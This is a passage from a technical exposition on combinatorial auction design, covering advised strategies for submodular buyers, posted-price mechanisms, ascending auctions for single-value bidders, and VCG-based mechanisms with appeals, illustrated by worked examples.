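Now suppose the claim holds with one fewer item, and let $v_1$ and $p_1$ be the value and price of the first item the rule considers. If the rule skips this item, then $v_1 < 2p_1$. By submodularity, the item adds at most $v_1$ to any set, so removing it from $O$ can only increase the right side. We therefore only need to check sets $O$ without the item, and the claim holds for those by assumption.

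If the buyer buys the first item, the rule then applies to the remaining items as if the buyer's valuation were the value they add to the first. This new valuation is also submodular, so the claim holds for the remaining items. Putting the first item back adds $v_1 - p_1$ to the left side. If $O$ contains the item, the right side increases by $\tfrac{1}{2}v_1 - p_1$, which is no more than $v_1 - p_1$. If $O$ does not contain it, the right side increases by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}v_1$. This is also no more than $v_1 - p_1$, because the buyer buys the item only if $v_1 \ge 2p_1$. The claim therefore holds in every case.

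The rule needs only one pass through the items, so a buyer facing 1,000 items evaluates about 1,000 bundles. Earlier work on submodular functions gives a randomized method with $c = d = 1 - 1/e$, but Cai and colleagues prefer the simpler rule because it is deterministic. Similar oracles have since appeared in work on auctions with one buyer and many sellers, including *Procurement Auctions via Approximately Optimal Submodular Optimization* (2024).

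### Prices that protect welfare

The advice secures utility for the buyer, whereas the seller cares about welfare. Whether the buyer's utility protects welfare depends on the prices.

Any reference allocation, such as the best one, gives each buyer $i$ a bundle $S_i$. Supporting prices $q$ for this allocation split the value of each bundle among its items, so that $q(S_i) = v_i(S_i)$. The prices in any part of a bundle must also add up to no more than that part is worth alone, so that $q(T) \le v_i(T)$ for every $T$ inside $S_i$. For example, if the reference allocation gives A and B to the buyer in the table, their joint value of 5 could be split into 4 for A and 1 for B, or into 2 and 3. XOS valuations always have supporting prices, because one of the additive valuations that make up the maximum equals the bundle's value and never exceeds the value of any part. Submodular valuations are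 all XOS, so they have supporting prices too.

In the fixed-price lemma of Cai and colleagues, a seller posts the price $d q_j/2$ on each item $j$. If every buyer gets at least the utility that a $(c,d)$-approximate demand oracle guarantees, welfare is at least $\min(c,d)/2$ times that of the reference allocation, regardless of the order in which buyers arrive.

1. Let $A_i$ be the part of buyer $i$'s reference bundle that nobody ever buys. All of it was still for sale when buyer $i$ arrived.
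2. The benchmark divides the posted prices by $d$, so $A_i$ costs $q(A_i)/2$ there. It is worth at least $q(A_i)$ to the buyer. The benchmark is therefore at least $q(A_i)/2$, and the buyer's utility is at least $c\,q(A_i)/2$.
3. Every item that somebody buys brings in revenue of $d q_j/2$.
4. Welfare equals the buyers' total utility plus the revenue. Each item in the reference allocation contributes at least $c q_j/2$ if it stays unsold and $d q_j/2$ if it sells. Adding these up gives

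$$\text{welfare} \ge \frac{\min(c,d)}{2}\sum_i v_i(S_i).$$

Posting half of each supporting price secures half of the reference welfare if buyers answer demand queries exactly, but if they follow the advice instead, the seller posts a quarter of each price and secures a quarter of the welfare. The extra discount makes up for the higher prices in the benchmark.

The lemma also explains how Ana's mistake, which lowered her utility by only 1, could reduce welfare by 598 when the south licence was worth 600 to Ben. The price of 3 for that licence was far too low. Halving the supporting prices gives 3.5 for north and 300 for south, and buying both would then leave Ana with a utility of −294.5. More generally, if buyer $i$'s utility falls short of the guaranteed level by $e_i$, the same four steps still work, and the lower bound on welfare drops by only the sum of the $e_i$. At these prices, a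 buyer can still greatly reduce welfare by misreading 300 as 3, but not by making a mistake that barely lowers their own utility.

### When buying nothing follows the advice

The benchmark can be zero, which makes the guarantee trivial. If A, B and C cost 2.1, 1.6 and 1.6, then at doubled prices every bundle costs more than its value, and the rule selects no items. A buyer who buys nothing therefore follows the advice, although B and C together would have given a utility of 2.8 and A alone 1.9.

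This is too lenient as a description of sensible behaviour. A buyer who knows that A is worth 4 and costs 2.1 would normally buy it, and the advice could easily include checking single items. That would help in simple cases like this one, but it cannot eliminate the problem, because in the construction with friends the benchmark is also zero, and finding even a small fraction of the available utility is NP-hard.

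The welfare guarantee still holds because, by the second step in the lemma's proof, the benchmark at the right prices is at least half the total supporting price of the unsold items in the buyer's reference bundle. The benchmark can be zero only if every item in that bundle with a positive supporting price has sold, and then the revenue already accounts for those items. If the buyer in the example is alone, B and C have supporting prices of 3 each, and the seller posts 0.75 for each. At doubled prices, the pair still gives a utility of 3, so buying nothing goes against the advice.

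At prices of 2.1, 1.6 and 1.6, the buyer may therefore leave without buying anything, and the lemma does not rule this out because the prices are too high. The welfare guarantee depends on finding suitable prices, which depend on valuations that the seller does not know.

### How the seller finds the prices

Asking buyers for their supporting prices would encourage them to misreport, so Assadi and Singla estimate the prices from what some buyers purchase and use the estimates only for other buyers. Cai and colleagues adapt this mechanism.

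1. The seller places each buyer in a sample with probability 1/2 and offers the sample all the items as a single lot in a second-price auction. With probability 1/2, the result is final. This protects welfare if one buyer accounts for a large share of it. Otherwise, the winner's value sets a range for the item prices.
2. The seller divides the remaining buyers at random into one large group and a number of small groups, where the number of small groups is of order $\log\log m$.
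3. Each small group takes part in a few fixed-price auctions at different price levels. For each item, the next group starts from the highest price at which the item sold.
4. After each small group, the mechanism may stop and make one of that group's auctions final. If it never stops, the large group buys at the final prices.

Suppose there are 16 price levels, $\gamma^0$ to $\gamma^{15}$, and each group takes part in four auctions. The first group sees an item at $\gamma^0$, $\gamma^4$, $\gamma^8$ and $\gamma^{12}$. If the item sells at $\gamma^8$ but not at $\gamma^{12}$, the second group sees it at $\gamma^8$ to $\gamma^{11}$. If the highest price at which it then sells is $\gamma^9$, the estimate is $\gamma^9$. Each group divides the number of possible levels by four. The full range has about $\log m$ levels, so the number of groups needed grows only as $\log\log m$.

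A sale does not prove that the price is right, because the wrong buyer may have bought the item. Assadi and Singla's central lemma shows that each round of auctions still either improves the prices or produces a good allocation. If many suitably priced items remain unsold, an average buyer from the later groups could find a good bundle among them. The current group is a random sample of the same buyers and chose from a fuller stock, so its members must have done at least as well on average, which makes the allocation good. If few such items remain unsold, the sales are a good guide for the next round. Some items may still sell above their proper level, but they cannot make up a large share of the optimum. Because the levels are a factor $\gamma$ apart, the buyers who took them would otherwise have received more value than the highest possible welfare.

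Let $\beta$ be the number of small groups. If every round improves the prices, the final auction achieves a fraction of order $1/\beta$ of the optimum. Otherwise, some round already achieves a fraction of order $1/\beta^2$, but the mechanism stops at that round with probability only about $1/\beta$, so the expected fraction is of order $1/\beta^3$.

This leads to the main theorem of Cai and colleagues, that for any number of submodular buyers, a polynomial-time mechanism guarantees an $O((\log\log m)^3)$-approximation to the optimum in implementation in advised strategies. Assadi and Singla's bound is the same, but for buyers who answer demand queries exactly. The only essential change to the price-finding stage is to multiply every price by $d$. For any other class of XOS valuations with a polynomial-time $(c,d)$-approximate demand oracle, the guaranteed fraction of the optimum is multiplied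 by $\min(c,d)$.

Two details make it rational to follow the advice. Each buyer belongs to only one group and submits all their choices at once, so no buyer can threaten to punish another in a later auction. Every auction also has some chance of being final, so replacing a set with a better one always raises the buyer's expected utility. With five small groups and four auctions for each, however, a choice in the first group has only a 2.5% chance of counting. Buyers may not bother to run a program or judge hundreds of bundles for such a small chance, and the estimated prices depend on their choices.

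### Bounds since 2019

Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla (2020), in *Improved Truthful Mechanisms for Subadditive Combinatorial Auctions*, replace the series of auctions for each group with a binary search. Each item starts with about $3\log_2 m$ candidate prices. In each round, one group of buyers sees the middle candidate price for each item. If the item sells, the seller discards the lower half of its candidates; if not, the upper half. The seller picks one of the $\beta + 1$ rounds at random to be the final one. For buyers who answer demand queries exactly, this raises the guarantee to a constant multiple of $1/(\log\log m)^2$ for submodular and XOS valuations, and of $1/(\log\log m)^3$ for subadditive ones.

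Their paper does not consider advised buyers, but for submodular valuations the proof carries over with a small change. For each item in a buyer's optimal bundle, the proof counts the revenue if the item sells at or above its proper price, and the utility the buyer could have gained from it if it stays unsold at or below that price. Only the utility part requires exact answers. If the seller multiplies all prices by $d$, the revenue part is also multiplied by $d$, and by the definition of the oracle an advised buyer still gets at least $c$ times the utility that the proof needs. The combined factor, $1/2$ in the original proof, becomes $\min(c, d/2)$, which is $1/4$ with the simple buying rule. Advised buyers therefore lose only a factor of two and keep a guarantee of order $1/(\log\log m)^2$.

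The results for XOS and subadditive buyers do not carry over in this way. Cai and colleagues show that no algorithm making polynomially many value queries can be an oracle for XOS valuations with $c$ and $d$ both of order $m^{-1/2+\varepsilon}$. If one existed, the mechanism and the advice together would divide items among honest XOS buyers better than is possible with so few queries. Advice cannot remove this difficulty, because the allocation problem is just as hard when everyone is honest. The paper also gives a method that nearly reaches the limit, even for subadditive buyers. It compares the most profitable single item with the bundle of all items worth more than $1 + \sqrt{m}$ times their price and takes whichever has the higher utility, which achieves $c = 1/\sqrt{m}$ and $d = 1/(1+\sqrt{m})$.

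The asymptotic bounds are a poor guide to auctions of realistic size. With a million items, $\log_2 m$ is about 20, while $(\log_2\log_2 m)^3$ is about 80. Ignoring constants, the 2019 guarantee beats the 2012 guarantee of order $1/\log m$ only when there are more than about $10^{295}$ items. With constants included, the proof by Assadi, Kesselheim and Singla guarantees at most 1/576 of the optimum for 1,024 items and exact answers, whereas $1/\sqrt{m}$ is 1/32. Actual welfare may be far higher, but establishing that would require measurements. The theorem is more persuasive as evidence that posted prices can work even if submodular buyers do not solve their NP-hard problem exactly.

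For many buyers, the bounds have not improved since 2020. Ron and colleagues call it a major open problem whether randomized truthful mechanisms can guarantee a constant fraction of the optimum with polynomial communication. *The Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design, Revisited* (Qiu, 2026) still cites the bound of order $1/(\log\log m)^2$ for XOS buyers. It also shows that, under standard conditions on payments, a deterministic mechanism with dominant strategies and polynomial communication cannot guarantee much more than $1/m^{1/7}$ of the optimum, even for gross substitutes valuations.

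For exactly two submodular buyers, Qiu raises the guarantee from 50% to about 61.8%. The mechanism gives away some items at random. For each remaining item, both buyers report a value, and the one with the higher report may buy it at the price the other reported. Each buyer then takes their favourite set from the items they may buy. Qiu limits only communication, so this last step again requires an exact demand query. The fixed-price lemma does not apply here, because a rival's report sets each price and the seller cannot apply the discount that advised buyers need. It is therefore open whether two advised buyers would still reach 61.8%.

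## An ascending auction for bidders with one value and several acceptable bundles

Advice restates an idea that Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov introduced in *Single-Value Combinatorial Auctions and Algorithmic Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (2009) to analyse an ascending auction. The buyers face the hard search when prices are posted, but in this auction the seller faces it, and the bidders mostly decide whether to raise their bids.

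The auction is for single-value bidders, each of whom has a list of acceptable bundles, values all of them equally, and gets nothing from a bundle that contains none of them. For example, if a network owner sells the exclusive use of its links, a firm that wants to connect two towns may value every route between them equally. Half a route is worth nothing to the firm, so the links are complements, and these bidders fall outside the submodular and XOS classes. Both the value and the list are private, and the list may be exponentially long. The seller has to choose winners whose bundles do not overlap, which is NP-hard.

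### Doubling bids when only the values are private

In the simplest case, each bidder wants one bundle and the seller knows which one. Suppose the seller has an algorithm that achieves at least $1/c$ of the optimum when it knows the values. Running it once on reported values can be truthful only if a higher bid never turns a winner into a loser. Many good methods lack this property, including running several heuristics and keeping the best result. Babaioff and colleagues therefore run the algorithm repeatedly:

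1. Every bid starts at 1, which is also the lowest value a bidder may have.
2. The seller runs the algorithm on the current bids to find provisional winners, adding any loser whose bundle is still free. If the new winners' bids add up to less than the previous winners' bids, the previous winners stay.
3. Each loser either doubles their bid or retires for good.
4. The seller repeats steps 2 and 3 until every remaining bidder is a winner. The winners receive their bundles and pay their last bids.

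Losers only have to answer yes or no, as in the clock auctions that the United States later used for broadcast spectrum. Their dominant strategy is to double their bid whenever the new bid would not exceed their value. Retiring earlier guarantees a utility of zero, and bidding more than the bundle is worth can never bring a profit.

However many bidders take part, the number of rounds $J$ is at most $2\log_2 v_{\max} + 1$, where $v_{\max}$ is the highest value. If a bidder is still losing, some winner's bundle must overlap with theirs. These two bidders can never have won together, so at least one of them has doubled their bid in every earlier round. Neither can double more than $\log_2 v_{\max}$ times, which gives the bound.

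The bound on rounds also limits the loss of welfare. Bidders who retire have bid at least half their value. The algorithm's guarantee means that the best selection from those who retire in a given round has total bids of at most $c$ times the current winners' bids, and so a total value of at most $2c$ times the final welfare. Adding up the rounds and the winners themselves gives

$$\text{optimum} \le (2cJ + 1)\cdot\text{welfare}.$$

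With values up to 1,000 and an algorithm that guarantees half the optimum, this is 1/81.

Some of this loss can actually occur, even if the seller solves every allocation problem exactly. Suppose there are four items, and four bidders each want a different one, which they value at 8. Four other bidders want the first item, the first two, the first three and all four, and value these bundles at 2, 4, 8 and 16 respectively. The optimal welfare is 32, but the auction ends with 16. The single-item bidders win early and so have no reason to raise their bids. When the bidder who wants all four items bids 16, their bids are only 8, 4, 2 and 1, which add up to 15. In general, the auction loses a factor of $\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2 v_{\max}$ in such examples.

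If each bidder has several acceptable bundles and the seller knows them all, the argument about overlapping bundles fails. Babaioff and colleagues give an example in which $n$ bidders compete for $n-1$ items, any $n-1$ of them can win together, and the auction takes $n$ rounds. They fix this by treating the first bundle a bidder provisionally wins as the only one that bidder wants. The auction keeps its dominant strategies, but the loss grows to a factor of order $\log^2 v_{\max}$.

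### Why private bundles remove the dominant strategy

When the bundles are private, a bidder can also lie about which bundles it wants. Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov show this in *Mechanism Design for Single-Value Domains* (2005) with a greedy mechanism that is truthful if the seller knows the bundles. Five towns lie on a ring. One firm bids \$10 to connect towns 1 and 2, and another bids \$5 to connect towns 1 and 5. A third firm values a connection between towns 1 and 2 at \$100. If it reports this honestly, it wins the direct link and pays \$10, the lowest bid that would still have won. If it claims to want a route between towns 5 and 2, it wins the two links through town 1, including the one it needs. It then pays nothing, because no other firm had bid on the route through towns 3 and 4, so any bid would have won that route.

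In their second auction, Babaioff and colleagues do not ask for the list at all. Each bidder has an active bundle, which starts as the full set of $m$ items and can only shrink. Each round works as follows:

1. The seller goes through the remaining bidders from the highest bid to the lowest and builds a greedy list. A bidder who is not currently winning may shrink their active bundle to at most $\sqrt{m}$ items that nobody on the list holds. Anyone with an active bundle this small joins the list if it fits.
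2. The seller compares three sets of winners: the greedy list, the previous winners, and the highest bidder alone. Each set also includes any bidder with a small active bundle that fits. The set with the highest total bid provisionally wins.
3. Each loser doubles their bid or retires.

At the end, the winners receive their active bundles and pay their last bids.

A firm with two possible routes can now name one early and perhaps win before its bid has to rise, but it then gives up the other route permanently. If it waits, it keeps both options but may have to double its bid. The better choice depends on what the other firms want, so the firm has no dominant strategy.

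### Algorithmic implementation in undominated strategies

Babaioff and colleagues give up on predicting a single strategy for each bidder. In their definition, a mechanism is an algorithmic implementation of a $c$-approximation if there is a set of strategies $D$ with two properties:

1. Every combination of strategies from $D$ leads to at least $1/c$ of the optimum, and the mechanism runs in polynomial time.
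2. For every strategy outside $D$, some strategy in $D$ dominates it, and the player can compute this improvement in polynomial time.

As with advice, the improvement starts from the player's own plan. Cai and colleagues point out a small gap in the definition, which does not require the improvement step to leave strategies in $D$ unchanged. With that requirement added, $D$ is exactly the set of strategies that follow advice.

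In the second auction, $D$ contains every strategy in which a bidder never bids more than their active bundle is worth to them, does not retire until their bid is at least half their value, and takes a last chance to win. This last chance arises when the bidder is certain to lose the round without shrinking their bundle and could not afford to double their bid afterwards. They then name an acceptable bundle if a small enough one is available. Doing so cannot leave them worse off, since their utility would otherwise be zero.

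A full strategy covers exponentially many situations, so no fast algorithm could write out an improved one. The improvement step instead checks each decision as the bidder reaches it. The auction also assumes that bidders can find an acceptable bundle of at most $\sqrt{m}$ items within a given set. For routes this is an easy shortest-path problem, but for other kinds of bundles the search could be hard.

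### Three bidders and four links

Suppose four links form a ring. Link 1 joins towns P and Q, link 2 joins Q and R, link 3 joins R and S, and link 4 joins S and P.

| Bidder | Wants to connect | Acceptable routes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | P and R | Links 1 and 2, or links 3 and 4 | 10 |
| Emil | P and Q | Link 1, or links 2, 3 and 4 | 6 |
| Fay | Q and R | Link 2, or links 1, 3 and 4 | 5 |

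The best allocation gives links 3 and 4 to Dina, link 1 to Emil and link 2 to Fay, for a welfare of 21. With four links, bidders can name bundles of at most two. Emil and Fay name their direct link as soon as it is available and double their bids while they can afford to. When bids are equal, the seller asks Dina first, then Emil, then Fay, and the current winners remain winners in a tie.

Suppose Dina names links 1 and 2 immediately.

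| Round | Dina's bid | Emil's bid | Fay's bid | Provisional winners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Dina |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Emil and Fay |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | Emil and Fay |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | Emil and Fay |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 2 | Dina |
| 6 | 8 | 4 | 4 | Dina |

In round 2, Emil and Fay have the highest bids, so they choose first and name links 1 and 2. Dina can no longer switch to links 3 and 4, and has to outbid Emil and Fay. After round 6, Emil and Fay would have to bid 8, which is more than their routes are worth, so they retire. Dina pays 8 and gets a utility of 2. Links 3 and 4 remain unsold, and welfare is 10, or 48% of the optimum.

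Now suppose Dina waits for one round. Emil and Fay name links 1 and 2 and provisionally win, and Dina doubles her bid to 2. In round 2 she sees which links they hold and names the other two. All three bidders win, Dina pays 2 and gets a utility of 8, and welfare is 21.

Both strategies belong to $D$, and neither dominates the other. If Emil and Fay had needed only links 3 and 4, naming links 1 and 2 immediately would have cost Dina 1, while waiting would have cost her 2.

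The general guarantee allows both results, and much worse ones. For four items and values up to 10, the constants in the proof guarantee only 1/792 of the optimum. A direct argument gives a better bound. The winners' total bid is always at least as high as the highest bid, and nobody retires before bidding half their value, so welfare is at least half the highest value. Here that means at least 5 out of 21.

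### Comparison with equilibrium

A guarantee for Nash equilibrium would not have to cover the run in which Dina blocks the others, because her best response to Emil and Fay is to name links 3 and 4 immediately and win them for 1. But to find that response, she would have to know which links the others want, and she cannot learn this from the auction before she chooses.

Algorithmic implementation doesn't require Dina to know this, or even to believe that Emil and Fay are rational. She only has to avoid strategies that she can easily improve on, whatever they do. If she chooses at random among strategies in $D$, the guarantee still holds. The drawbacks are that the designer cannot predict the outcome, Dina may regret her choice, and the proof has to cover every combination of strategies in $D$. These drawbacks seem acceptable for an auction that firms enter once, with little information about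 their rivals. Firms that meet repeatedly might learn to avoid the worst combinations, and the guarantee would then understate how well the auction performs.

The concept also works without rounds. *Impersonation-Based Mechanisms* (Babaioff, Lavi and Pavlov, 2006) considers bidders who each want one private bundle and might gain by claiming to want a larger one. Its mechanism lets a bidder submit one value with a chain of bundles, each contained in the next, and treats every bundle as a separate bidder. If any of these wins, the real bidder receives the smallest bundle in the chain. For suitable algorithms, any strategy that misstates the value or leaves out the bundle the bidder really wants is easy to improve, and the mechanism keeps the algorithm's original guarantee despite the extra bundles.

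### The guarantee and its limits

For single-value bidders with private bundles, the ascending auction guarantees a fraction of the optimum of order

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{m}\,\log^2 v_{\max}}.$$

The factor $\sqrt{m}$ comes from bidders who retire even though the best allocation would serve them. At most $\sqrt{m}$ of these bidders can receive bundles of at least $\sqrt{m}$ items in that allocation, and none of them has outbid the highest bidder. A bidder who receives a smaller bundle in that allocation would have named it at their last chance, unless someone on the greedy list with at least as high a bid already held one of its items. Each bidder on that list holds at most $\sqrt{m}$ items and so blocks at most $\sqrt{m}$ of these smaller bundles.

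One factor of $\log v_{\max}$ arises because bidders retire in different rounds, as in the first auction. The other arises because some bidders, like Dina, name the wrong bundle. Those who first shrink in the same round name bundles that do not overlap, so the seller could serve them all at once. The number of rounds therefore limits the loss from wrong choices.

Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction $1/m^{1/2-\varepsilon}$ for any $\varepsilon > 0$, even if every bidder is honest and wants only one bundle. The auction's guarantee is therefore within a factor of order $\log^2 v_{\max}$ of the best possible. At realistic sizes, however, the guarantee is weak. Selling all the items as one lot in a second-price auction already guarantees $1/m$. With values up to 1,000 and the constants in the proof, the ascending auction's guarantee is better only above about 2.8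 million items.

Babaioff and colleagues left open whether a deterministic dominant-strategy mechanism could reach order $1/\sqrt{m}$ for the same bidders in polynomial time. Dobzinski, Ron and Vondrák (2022), in *On the Hardness of Dominant Strategy Mechanism Design*, prove that such mechanisms cannot guarantee much more than $1/m$ with polynomial communication, provided that losers pay nothing and the seller never pays a bidder. Their proof uses single-value bidders with private bundles, so the answer is no if values can be large enough. But the proof needs values up to $2^{2^m}$, for which $\log^2 v_{\max}$ is exponential in $m$ and the ascending auction has no useful guarantee either. The result therefore doesn't show that the ascending auction achieves more than dominant-strategy mechanisms can. Randomized dominant-strategy mechanisms do reach order $1/\sqrt{m}$ with polynomial communication.

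The 2009 paper also raised the question of whether algorithmic implementation achieves more than dominant strategies in any setting. Set-For-Free with advice is one such setting for polynomial-time mechanisms, under standard complexity assumptions.

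## VCG auctions with an approximate allocation rule and appeals

Bidders in the ascending auction can choose among several reasonable strategies, while in VCG the only reasonable one is to report honestly. But VCG requires the seller to find the exact optimal allocation, which is usually NP-hard. A seller might keep the VCG payments and use a fast approximate algorithm for the allocation, which Nisan and Ronen call a VCG-based mechanism. They prove that in nearly all such mechanisms some bidders can gain by lying, and propose a fix that lets each bidder submit a program to look for a better result.

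### One item and the wrong winner

The simplest example has one item and three bidders. Alice values the item at \$2 million, Bob at \$1.7 million and Carol at \$1 million. The algorithm always mistakenly gives the item to the second-highest bidder, who pays the third-highest declaration. If everyone bids honestly, Bob wins and pays \$1 million, and welfare is 85% of the optimum.

Alice can do better by declaring \$1.5 million. She then comes second and pays \$1 million for an item worth twice that to her. If Bob expects this, he wants to declare less than \$1.5 million, and then Alice wants to declare even less. Nobody has a dominant strategy, and the result depends on what the bidders believe about each other. If Bob drops to \$0.9 million while Alice stays at \$1.5 million, Carol comes second with her honest declaration and wins, and welfare falls to 50% of the optimum.

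No seller would use this algorithm for a single item, but with many items every fast algorithm makes some mistakes, and bidders may find ways to exploit them. Lehmann, O'Callaghan and Shoham found in *Truth Revelation in Approximately Efficient Combinatorial Auctions* that VCG payments also fail to make a greedy auction truthful.

### Lying pays only if it helps the algorithm

Let $w$ be the list of declarations and $k(w)$ the allocation that the algorithm picks. Under the VCG formula, bidder $i$ receives the other bidders' total declared value for this allocation, plus a term $h_i$ that depends only on what the others submit. This term is usually negative and large enough that winners end up paying. If the bidder's real valuation is $v_i$, their utility is

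$$u_i = v_i(k(w)) + \sum_{j \ne i} w_j(k(w)) + h_i(w_{-i}),$$

where $w_{-i}$ stands for the declarations of everyone except $i$. As under exact VCG, the first two terms add up to total welfare, counted with the bidder's real valuation and the others' declared ones. With an inexact algorithm, a lie therefore pays if it leads the algorithm to a better allocation, and only then.

Alice's lie fits this description. Applied in full, the formula also pays some losers. Let $h_i$ be minus the welfare that the algorithm would achieve without bidder $i$. Without Alice, the item would go to Carol, for a welfare of 1 (in millions). If everyone is honest, Alice loses and receives Bob's 1.7 minus 1, or 0.7. If she declares 1.5 and wins, her utility is 2 − 1 = 1. The lie gains her 0.3, which is also the increase in welfare.

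A bidder can therefore never gain more by lying than the gap between the best possible welfare and the welfare the algorithm achieves when that bidder is honest. A good algorithm keeps this gap small relative to total welfare, but it may still be large for one bidder. If 1,000 bidders share a welfare of \$1 billion and the algorithm achieves 99% of the optimum, the gap is about \$10 million, ten times the average bidder's share.

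Sun, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Based Auctions for Multi-Winner Banner Ads*, measured the incentive to lie in an auction where several advertisers share one computer-generated image. Each advertiser's value depends on how well the image matches a description of what they want to show. The auction generates candidate images, keeps the one with the highest welfare and charges VCG-style payments. The auction is not truthful, but the incentive to lie shrinks as the number of candidates grows. The formula predicts this because more candidates leave less room for improvement.

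### Why truthful versions are optimal or unreasonable

Some inexact algorithms keep VCG truthful. An algorithm's range is the set of all allocations it can produce, and the algorithm is maximal in its range if it always picks the best allocation in that set. For example, an algorithm that sells all the items as one lot to the highest bidder never splits the lot, but it always picks the best allocation that keeps the lot whole. With VCG payments, an auction that uses a maximal-in-range algorithm is exact VCG over a smaller set of allocations, so it is truthful.

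Nisan and Ronen prove that combinatorial auctions have essentially no other truthful VCG-based mechanisms. For some valuations $v$, any other such mechanism would pick an allocation worse than $y$, the best in its range, although it picks $y$ for some other declarations $w$. The proof reaches a contradiction by changing one bidder's valuation at a time.

1. Start from $w$, where the algorithm picks $y$. Replace each $w_i$ in turn with a valuation $z_i$ that equals $v_i$, except that any bundle containing bidder $i$'s share of $y$ is worth a huge sum. The algorithm must keep picking $y$. If it switched to another allocation $x$ when a bidder changed to $z_i$, truthfulness would require $x$ to be better than $y$, which the bidder could still obtain by declaring $w_i$. Because of the huge sum, $x$ must include the bidder's share of $y$, so it can be better only by giving the others more value.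 But then $x$ would also have been better when the bidder's valuation was $w_i$, and declaring $z_i$ would have been a profitable lie.
2. Now replace each $z_i$ in turn with $v_i$. Throughout, $y$ remains the best allocation in the range. A bidder with valuation $v_i$ could obtain it by declaring $z_i$, so a truthful mechanism must also pick $y$ when the bidder declares $v_i$. After the last replacement, the algorithm picks $y$ for $v$, which contradicts the assumption.

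The argument excludes valuations at which two allocations tie, and it works only if valuations have no upper bound. Nisan and Ronen do not know whether the theorem still holds with one.

An auction is called reasonable if a bidder who is the only one to want an item always gets it. A truthful VCG-based auction that is not always optimal must have at least one allocation that it never chooses. Suppose each bidder wants exactly the bundle that this allocation would give them. No two bidders want the same item, but the auction cannot satisfy everyone, so somebody misses an item that only they want. For example, if the government sold its two licences as one lot, and Ana wanted only north and Ben only south, the winner would also get the licence that only the other wanted. Therefore, unless P = NP, every truthful VCG-based combinatorial auction that runs in polynomial time is unreasonable.

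When the mechanism buys instead of selling, the loss can be unlimited. Suppose a buyer needs one of two routes through a network, which cost their owners 10 and 12, and the algorithm picks the route that costs 12. To keep the mechanism truthful, the algorithm must still pick that route if its owner reports a cost of 12 million. Otherwise, an owner whose real cost is 12 could report 12 million to make the algorithm pick the cheaper route. The owner would gain 2, because VCG payments raise each owner's utility by the amount that total cost falls. Nisan and Ronen prove for a wide class of such problems that a truthful VCG-based mechanism is either always optimal or sometimes arbitrarily far from optimal.

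In *Approximations by Computationally-Efficient VCG-Based Mechanisms*, Dobzinski and Nisan (2006) construct an auction for $m$ identical items that is "unreasonable" in this sense but always achieves at least half the optimum. With $n$ bidders, the seller packs the items into $n^2$ equal bundles, plus one for any remainder, and finds the best way to hand out whole bundles.

To see why this gives at least half the best possible welfare, suppose 10 bidders compete for a million items, so each bundle holds 10,000. In the best allocation without bundles, some bidder gets at least 100,000 items. If that bidder accounts for at least half the welfare, giving them everything keeps at least half. Otherwise, the other nine account for more than half, and the seller can use the first bidder's items to round their shares up to whole bundles, which takes at most 90,000 items. The seller finds the best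 allocation of bundles, which is at least as good as either of these.

Half the optimum is also the most that any fast VCG-based mechanism can guarantee in this setting, whereas fast algorithms given honest input can get arbitrarily close to the optimum. For combinatorial auctions with many submodular bidders, Dobzinski and Nisan show that VCG-based mechanisms cannot guarantee more than a fraction of order $1/m^{1/6}$ of the optimum without exponential communication.

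Designers still use restricted ranges where a suitable one exists. *Inference Auctions* (2026), for example, schedules users' requests on a shared platform by finding the exact optimum within one family of schedules. Randomization can also keep an auction truthful. Babaioff and colleagues describe a method by Lavi and Swamy that turns certain algorithms into mechanisms that are truthful in expectation. But its guarantee holds only on average, and the seller cannot run it several times and keep the best result, because that would make lying profitable again.

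### The second-chance mechanism

In a VCG auction with an approximate allocation rule, a bidder's only motive for lying is to improve the allocation. Nisan and Ronen's second-chance mechanism therefore lets bidders propose improvements without lying about their own values.

1. The seller publishes the allocation algorithm $k$ and a time limit for appeals.
2. Each bidder submits a declaration $w_i$ and an appeal $l_i$. The appeal is a program that reads everyone's declarations and may return a different list of declarations for the algorithm to try.
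3. The seller runs $k$ on the original declarations $w$ and on the list that each appeal returns, and ignores any appeal that exceeds the time limit.
4. The seller compares all the resulting allocations by their welfare according to $w$ and chooses the best.
5. Payments follow the VCG formula for the chosen allocation. The term $h_i$ may depend on the other bidders' declarations and appeals, but not on anything that bidder $i$ submits.

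Bidders write their appeals without knowing the others' valuations, but the appeals run after all the declarations are in. An appeal returns a list of declarations and can change any bidder's entry in it. These changes affect only which allocations the algorithm produces, because the seller judges every allocation by the original declarations. A useless appeal therefore wastes computing time but does not lower welfare.

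If everyone reports their true valuation, welfare is at least as high as the algorithm alone would achieve. For submodular bidders, this can guarantee about 63% of the optimum, far more than any known guarantee for posted prices with many buyers. However, the argument that bidders will behave as required is weaker. Bidders must also submit reports as long as those under VCG, a problem Nisan and Ronen set aside.

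### A bidder who hides an interest in single items

In an example from Nisan and Ronen, a bidder values a pair of items at 3 million and either item alone at 1 million, written as {3, 1, 1}. The bidder notices that the algorithm often does better when they declare {3, 0, 0}, hiding their interest in single items.

For example, suppose the bidder is Hana and her only rival, Gus, wants only item 1. Among the allocations that serve as many bidders as possible, the algorithm picks the most valuable. As before, the payments use an $h_i$ equal to the negative of the welfare that the algorithm would achieve without bidder $i$.

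| Gus's value | Hana declares | Hana gets | Hana pays | Hana's utility | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | {3, 1, 1} | Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| 1.5 | {3, 0, 0} | Both items | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 2.5 | {3, 1, 1} | Item 2 | 0 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 2.5 | {3, 0, 0} | Both items | 2.5 | 0.5 | 3 |

The lie raises both Hana's utility and welfare by 0.5 if Gus's value is 1.5, and lowers both by 0.5 if it is 2.5. Hana does not know Gus's value when she submits her declaration, so without an appeal she has to decide whether to lie without knowing if it will help. If Gus also lies, a lie by Hana that seems to raise welfare may lower it, because her utility depends on the value Gus declares and not on his real one.

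With an appeal, Hana does not have to guess Gus's value. She declares {3, 1, 1} and submits a program that replaces her declaration with {3, 0, 0} and leaves Gus's unchanged. The seller runs the algorithm on both sets of declarations and keeps the better result. If Gus's value is 1.5, Hana gets both items and a utility of 1.5. If it is 2.5, she gets item 2 and a utility of 1.

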